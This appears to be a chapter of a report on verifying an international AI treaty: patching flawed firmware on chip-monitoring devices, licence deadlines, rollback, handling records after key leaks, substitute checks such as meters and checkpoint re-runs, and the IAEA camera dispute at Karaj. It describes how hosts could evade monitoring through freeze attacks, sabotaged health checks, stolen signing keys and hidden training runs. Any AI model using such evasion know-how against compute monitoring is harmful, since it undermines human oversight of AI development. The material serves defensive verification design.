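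If the fix goes out to one group of devices at a time, drawing the groups at random stops a host from leaving the machines that run a secret job until last. To make the draw fair, each approver can choose a random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number only after all the hashes are public. A program then combines the numbers to pick the devices. The last approver to reveal can work out the result beforehand and still block a draw it dislikes by withholding its number, so the treaty needs a penalty, such as putting that approver's devices in the next group.

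Drawing the first group device by device would disrupt almost every big job. If the group contains 1% of all devices, a job that uses 1,000 chips will almost certainly include at least one of them. Drawing whole clusters would disrupt fewer jobs, but the devices in a cluster share the same model and settings, so updating 1,000 of them would reveal less than updating 1,000 across many sites. Drawing twenty clusters of 50 devices would be a reasonable compromise.

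The parties could combine these methods by drawing a first group at random from the territory of all three approvers and updating everyone else in a few large reciprocal steps. In the hour-by-hour example, A and C sign the provisional patch at hour 72, and the last licence for the old firmware expires at hour 96. The first group could install the patch at hour 72, a quarter of each bloc's devices at hour 84, and the rest from hour 90. A device whose licence ran out before its update would use the fallback image for a few hours. This schedule leaves only twelve hours to test the patch on the first group, too short to reveal faults that take days to appear.

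### Making hosts install the fix

Aarne and Petrie consider leaving installation to the chip owners. Each owner would attest to the firmware on its devices and keep it up to date under threat of retaliation. This gives nobody a new way to stop a rival's chips. But the other parties would have to decide when a delay deserved punishment, and a host can nearly always find a respectable excuse, as Georgia did for its voting machines.

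An operating licence that requires a minimum firmware version replaces that judgement with a deadline, because a device still running the old firmware when its licence ends must update or fall back. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors could require evidence that past use met the rules before renewing a licence. That evidence could include an attestation of the firmware version.

The longest possible lag is the length of the licence, which would be three months if licences lasted as long as firmware does in Aarne and Petrie's example. The table assumes 100,000 devices with renewals spread evenly over time, hosts that all wait as long as they can, and the 5% daily risk of exploitation from earlier sections.

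| Licence length | Longest lag | Average lag | Flaw exploited before the last old licence ends | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 99% | About 1,100 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | Nearly 80% | About 3,300 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 30% | About 14,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 5% | 100,000 |

Computers can easily produce 100,000 signatures a day, but the approvers would have to keep their licence keys connected to an automatic system, where a thief could reach them more easily than in a vault. The approvers should use separate keys for licences, so that a thief who stole them couldn't sign firmware. Short licences also leave little time for repairs. If hosts renew halfway through each licence, a one-day licence gives them 12 hours to fix a broken link before chips stop, and a seven-day licence gives them three and a half days.

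Approvers have to choose a licence's length before they know about a flaw, because long licences issued in quiet times stay valid even if approvers switch to short ones in an emergency. One option is to give one-day licences to the largest clusters, which could hide the most computation, and licences of a week or more to smaller sites.

#### Sites without a network connection

Some data centres, especially military ones, may have no outside connection. A courier can still bring them the signed firmware and licences on a storage device, because the receiving device should judge an update by its signatures and not by how it arrived. For this reason, ENISA recommends treating the whole delivery network as untrusted. It also lists transfer to isolated systems among the common delivery methods.

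An isolated device is an easy target for a freeze attack because the host can keep giving it old files. ENISA and TUF both recommend that devices reject expired information, but a licence must then last longer than the gap between courier visits. With weekly visits and 14-day licences, the flaw could survive for two weeks at an isolated site, compared with a one-day limit at connected sites. A state that wanted to exploit flaws would have a reason to declare more of its sites isolated.

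Signed attestations of the firmware version also have to leave the site. If a one-way link only lets data in, the courier must carry them out, so the other parties learn which version the site was running some days earlier. They might accept that delay for a few small clusters, but they are unlikely to accept it for a data centre big enough to train a frontier model.

#### Intel's year of grace

Intel faces a commercial version of this problem. Its processors have protected areas that let customers run software on machines they don't control. Before sending secrets to such a machine, a customer can check an attestation of its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software its security depends on. When Intel fixes a flaw in the trusted computing base, it starts a "recovery" and publishes new reference data, which customers use to tell updated machines from outdated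 ones.

Customers can apply the new data immediately by asking for the "early" version, but the default changes only after 12 months. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* dates the latest recovery it lists to February 10, 2026, and the matching change in the default to February 10, 2027. A customer who uses the default in December 2026 can therefore still accept a machine as up to date even if it lacks the February fixes.

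The delay has practical causes. A host can install some fixes while the machine is running, but others need a restart or new start-up firmware from the computer's maker. Customers also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, posted by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, explains that they can ask for a level between the early one and the default if another recovery has begun in the meantime.

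A year's grace would be far too long for a flaw that lets a host cheat on a treaty, but the approvers could still copy the distinction between kinds of fix. They could allow a day for a fix that a running device can install and several days for one that requires restarting a cluster. They would also need a shared deadline for each fix. If A used Intel's early standard and B used the default, they would disagree for a year about whether the same host was complying.

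The reference data can be wrong too. According to Scott_R_Intel in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel's early data in May 2025 was too strict, so some machines needed new start-up firmware to get the best result when a runtime update should have been enough. Under a licence system, an error like this could stop chips whose owners had updated them correctly. A higher minimum version should therefore be tried on its own small group of devices first.

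### Withdrawing a faulty patch

If the first group of devices starts failing after the patch, engineers will want to reinstall the old firmware. Rollback protection is designed to prevent this because the old firmware has the flaw. If a device raises its minimum allowed version as soon as it installs a patch, engineers can't go back to the old firmware, but if it never raises the minimum, a host can restore the flaw at any time.

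ENISA's draft advice from May 2026 uses the example of a thermostat that tests an update before ruling out a return to the old firmware. The thermostat has two firmware slots and writes the update to the unused one. It then switches to that slot, and raises its rollback counter only after the new version has started successfully and passed its health checks. If the new version fails, the thermostat still has the old one.

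The host of a treaty device, unlike the owner of a thermostat, may have a reason to sabotage the health check. The host controls the power supply, so it could make every patched device crash during start-up and return to the flawed version, and the log would make the crash look accidental. After a failed update, a treaty device should therefore switch to the fallback image unless the approvers sign an order that allows the old firmware.

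AMD separates running a new version from committing to it. Its server processors can protect virtual machines from the company that operates the server, and the firmware for this feature keeps track of both a current and a committed version. AMD's specification gives an example:

1. The machine starts with version 1.51.1, which is both current and committed.
2. The operator installs version 1.51.21. This becomes the current version, but 1.51.1 remains the committed one, so the new firmware is provisional.
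3. If the new version works, the operator commits to it and both numbers become 1.51.21. If it doesn't, the operator reloads 1.51.1. Until then, the firmware rejects every other version.

The processor derives the key that signs its attestations partly from its security level. While the new firmware is provisional, that key can't reflect a higher level than the committed one. An operator therefore can't claim the higher level while it can still remove the fix, which prevents it from attesting to the new version and then reinstalling the old one.

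AMD lets the operator choose whether to commit an update or return to the old firmware. Under a treaty the operator would be the host, so the approvers would have to make that choice instead, for example by having the device commit automatically when they ratify a provisional patch. Until then, if the device checks its licence against the firmware version it is running, a host that returns to the old firmware could use it only until its last licence for that version expires.

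Software for using AMD's mechanism is still under development. Andersen (2026), in *crypto/ccp*, proposes code that would let Linux replace this firmware on a running machine. After some failed updates, the processor restores the old version by itself. After others, the administrator has to reload the old file. Linux doesn't keep that file, so treaty hosts should save a copy before they start an update.

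Andersen also found that updates across one version report a time-out even though they succeed, so the proposed code checks the processor's status before reporting a failure. A stop rule that only counted error messages would have halted that rollout unnecessarily.

If a fault appears only after the devices have committed, the approvers can reissue the old code under a higher number. Suppose version 7 has the malformed-message flaw and version 8, the fix, turns out to crash after a month. Version 9 could be version 7 with only the number changed. Reviewers can confirm this in minutes with a reproducible build, so they should be able to sign it quickly. Version 9 would bring back the old flaw, so the devices would again need an order to reject that type of message until a better fix was ready. In the hour-by-hour example, however, that order lasts four days and devices accept it only once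 in 90 days. The approvers would therefore need an exception to that limit for when they withdraw a patch, or the devices would have to run the fallback image instead.

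## How can compliance be checked in the meantime?

Even in the hour-by-hour example, some devices run exploitable firmware for 30 hours after the report, and a disputed patch could leave the parties with doubtful readings for weeks. During that time they need other ways to check each other, and they must decide how much of their existing evidence they can still trust. Nobody has yet had to do this for an AI treaty device. The substitute checks described here come from published designs, and the closest real case is a dispute over cameras at an Iranian nuclear workshop.

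### What happens to records already collected?

A valid signature on a record doesn't show that the device counted correctly, or even that the device made the signature. The value of old records therefore depends on what the flaw allowed.

| What the flaw allowed | Example | Old records | What the parties need besides the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a record before the device signed it | The malformed message | Doubtful from the day the host installed the flawed version | Other evidence about that period |
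| Copying the device's private key | A message that makes the device send out protected memory | Doubtful, unless another party held a copy before the key could have leaked | A new key for every exposed device |
| Neither | A message that only crashes the device | Sound, apart from gaps | An explanation for each gap |

If hosts installed the flawed version fourteen months before the report, fourteen months of totals are in question, even if nobody ever sent the malformed message. That message can only lower a count, so each total is a minimum. A total over the cap therefore still proves a violation, but the totals can no longer prove that a host complied.

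A flaw that lets an attacker run any code could belong in either of the first two rows. If the key is kept in separate hardware, the attacker can still make the device sign false records but can't extract the key. Engineers can show that a flaw exposes the key by extracting one from a test device, but it is much harder to show that the key is safe, so the parties should assume that it leaked until someone makes a good case that it didn't.

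### Why a leaked key outlives the patch

As in the SharePoint attacks, a stolen key still works after the patch. A host that has copied the private keys of 1,000 devices can install A's fix and still sign reports with any total and any date, each stating that the device runs the patched firmware. The other parties can't tell these from genuine reports by patched devices, so they can't rely on attestation of the installed version until those devices have new keys.

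*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that key revocation, which means telling everyone to stop accepting a key, is already a common function of cryptographic systems. The harder part is proving that a new key belongs to a real device. If the device introduces its new key by signing it with the old one, a thief can introduce a false key in the same way. A safer replacement could go like this:

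1. The host installs the patch, because the flawed firmware would leak the new key too.
2. The device generates a new key pair inside its own hardware.
3. A second key, which the factory put there, signs the new public key. Only read-only start-up code can use this factory key, and it does so before any updatable firmware runs.
4. The other parties add the new public key to their list and reject anything they receive under the old one.

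If the flaw could also have exposed the factory key, inspectors would have to visit each device, connect to it directly, check its enclosure and record its new public key. If each team can check 200 devices a day, 20 teams would need 25 days for a fleet of 100,000.

A thief can also use an old key to sign a record dated last year. The parties can prevent this if each host sends them a hash of its records every day. If they received the hashes for March, and the flawed version came out in June, nobody can use a key stolen through that flaw to rewrite the March records.

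### Which checks don't depend on the firmware?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

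FlexHEG devices belong to the network-tap layer, so a flaw in their firmware leaves five other layers in principle. In practice, only the three that depend on people may be usable, because the technical layers need much more research before states could rely on them. A determined state could get around inspections and cameras, so these count only as supplements. The starting times below are rough estimates.

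| Check | What it can replace | What it can't replace | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | A count of the chips, and evidence that nobody has moved or opened them | A record of what the chips computed | Days, if the treaty already gives access |
| Power meters | A rough estimate of how hard the chips worked | A record of what the work was | Days or weeks for a whole building, far longer for each chip |
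| Separate network taps | A second record of traffic between servers | A complete record, because there is too much data to store | Months or years, unless already in place |
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Protection against a dishonest chip designer | At once if the chips have them, otherwise after replacing the chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reports of deliberate cheating | A measured total | Days or weeks |
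| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no help from the host | Proof that other states can check | Already under way |

#### Power meters

A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's electricity use. Estimating the number of operations from the readings is difficult, because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the job. One method avoids part of this problem by comparing the hours that chips were switched on with the hours that the declared work needed.

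Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The host declares work that would take 4 million chip-hours at 50% of the chips' capacity, a level that well-run training jobs commonly reach. The host may have used the other 3.2 million chip-hours for a hidden second job, or it may have run the declared job inefficiently, at about 28% of capacity, which would take all 7.2 million. Because the meter readings fit both explanations, they would justify further questions but not an accusation.

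#### Network taps

A single server-level tap recording 100 gigabytes a second fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps therefore have to keep a random sample of the traffic, and nobody has fully worked out how to tell from such samples what a cluster was doing. Taps are also of little use if the host encrypts its traffic and doesn't share the key.

In the opening case, a tap could just look for the malformed message, which is much simpler. A random sample would nearly always miss that message, so the tap would have to keep every short control message and discard most of the bulk data. The parties would have to choose that setting before they knew about the flaw.

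#### People

Staff can start talking to inspectors sooner than engineers can install new equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a whistleblower programme in which all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors have secured. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so the employer can't tell who reported something. Many people may know about a large project. For example, the published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models.

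A single engineer can send a malformed message, though, and a state could restrict the hidden training run to a small group of loyal staff. That group can shrink further as AI agents take over more of the engineering. The absence of employee reports is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than a report would be of a violation.

### Checking the past

Inspectors can test a host's account of its past work by repeating some of it. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Suppose a host declares a run with 2,000 segments between checkpoints. The inspectors pick 60 at random, re-run them on computers that both sides have secured, and compare the results. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance of picking at least one is:

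1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This takes 3% of the original computation. For a run that used 10,000 chips for 60 days, that would still require 600 chips for a month. The inspectors also need to allow for small differences that don't indicate cheating, since results can vary with the hardware.

Re-running declared work can't reveal undeclared work, which is what the malformed message would hide, so inspectors have to combine re-runs with the power readings. The re-run confirms how much computation the declared work needed, and the meters show how much time is left over. A host might try to account for that time by declaring the same job twice after running it once, so inspectors should also look for near-duplicate jobs.

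After the patch, they could also draw a random sample of devices, check them for signs of opening and compare the stored firmware with the approved file. This would find lasting changes, but a message that lowered one total in working memory may have left no trace. If a tap kept the control messages, engineers could replay them to two test devices, one with the old firmware and one with the fix. Any difference between the totals would show how much the flawed device had dropped.

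These checks depend on material that someone stored before the incident:

- daily hashes of the signed records, held by the other parties
- power readings and control messages from equipment that doesn't run the treaty firmware
- checkpoints, code, training data and random settings for at least a sample of the declared work
- each device's public key and a history of its firmware versions

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that keeping the data people send to a large model adds only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the data may include medical records or classified intelligence. One suggestion is to delete the data after perhaps a few days, which would suit routine checks but leave nothing to examine if someone found a flaw a year later. As a compromise, inspectors could choose a small random sample from a list of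 hashes, without seeing the data, and the host could keep only that sample for several years.

### The cameras at Karaj

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has lost part of a stored record before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, its cameras monitored a workshop at Karaj, in Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal's extra monitoring measures. It let the cameras keep recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and the agency could see them only if Iran returned to the deal.

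On June 23, 2021, an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and didn't show them to inspectors until September 4. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes one camera as destroyed, one as badly damaged and two as apparently intact. Inspectors sealed the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. An unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the device had simply vanished.

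Later that September, Iran let IAEA inspectors service the equipment everywhere except the workshop at Karaj, where it turned them away on September 26. In October, Iran told the agency that Iranian security authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, and asked it to waive the equipment's legal immunity. The IAEA "categorically" rejected the suspicion. It had bought the cameras commercially, checked them on delivery and kept track of them since. The agency did not waive the immunity, but it offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras in front of IAEA staff.

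Iran and the IAEA settled the matter on December 15. Four days later, Iranian security and judicial officials examined a sample camera under the IAEA's terms, with technical documents and agency inspectors available. New cameras were running at Karaj by the end of the month, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The examination and installation took less than two weeks, after nearly six months without cameras.

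Nobody outside Iran can be sure what the workshop made in those months. Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed officials, that Iran had produced parts for about 170 centrifuges there since August. The IAEA couldn't confirm this. In June 2022 it concluded that it could never recover a full record of the centrifuge parts Iran had made since February 2021. It could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving recordings and the agency's other information.

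The same month, Iran endangered even that limited check by having the agency's extra monitoring equipment removed, including 27 cameras. The agency thought it could still check the declarations if it reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks, but a longer break would require much stricter measures. It would also have to confirm that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate before using them. The IAEA (2022) warned that the uncertainty would grow with time.

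In the Karaj dispute, the host's suspicion kept cameras out for months, and cameras are among the simplest substitutes an AI treaty could use. The dispute wasn't about a firmware flaw, though, and it became entangled with a failing nuclear deal. Treaty parties could reduce the risk of a similar delay by letting every host take apart sample cameras and meters when the treaty starts. They would also do well to keep copies of the records outside the host's territory, encrypted if necessary. An unrecorded period matters at least as much for AI as for centrifuges, because a model trained during it can be copied and used for years.

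### Do good substitutes make a slow patch tolerable?

Meters, inspectors and staff interviews are arguably enough in the meantime. If they would probably reveal a large training run, B's experts can spend 17 days on A's patch without giving anyone a safe chance to cheat. These checks need not be expensive either. The IAEA put its additional monitoring in Iran at €9.2 million a year, less than the illustrative $19.2 million that stopping 100,000 AI chips for four days would cost their owner.

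But an AI treaty would cover far more chips than Iran had sites to equip. Precise power readings might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. Relying on security features in the chips could mean replacing existing chips, which would cost about $120 billion for 4 million of Nvidia's H100s. The cheaper checks are more intrusive, since inspectors would question the host's engineers and re-run its training jobs. A host that objects to a few dozen lines of A's code may object even more to these checks.

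Substitutes can also fail together. Suppose two checks each miss a violation 30% of the time. If they are independent, both miss it 9% of the time, but adding a 10% chance that a single cause disables both doubles that to about 18%. The cause could be a shared supplier, shared code, or a host that refuses entry to all inspectors at once. Digital meters and taps also run firmware, which the same approvers might have to patch. Security features in processors can be vulnerable too. Researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone.

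If a flaw lets a host undercount, substitute checks that are already running could make a review of two or three weeks acceptable. Checks that the parties still have to negotiate probably couldn't, because the talks might take longer than the patch. If a flaw leaks a model's weights, even excellent monitoring of the host won't stop the theft.
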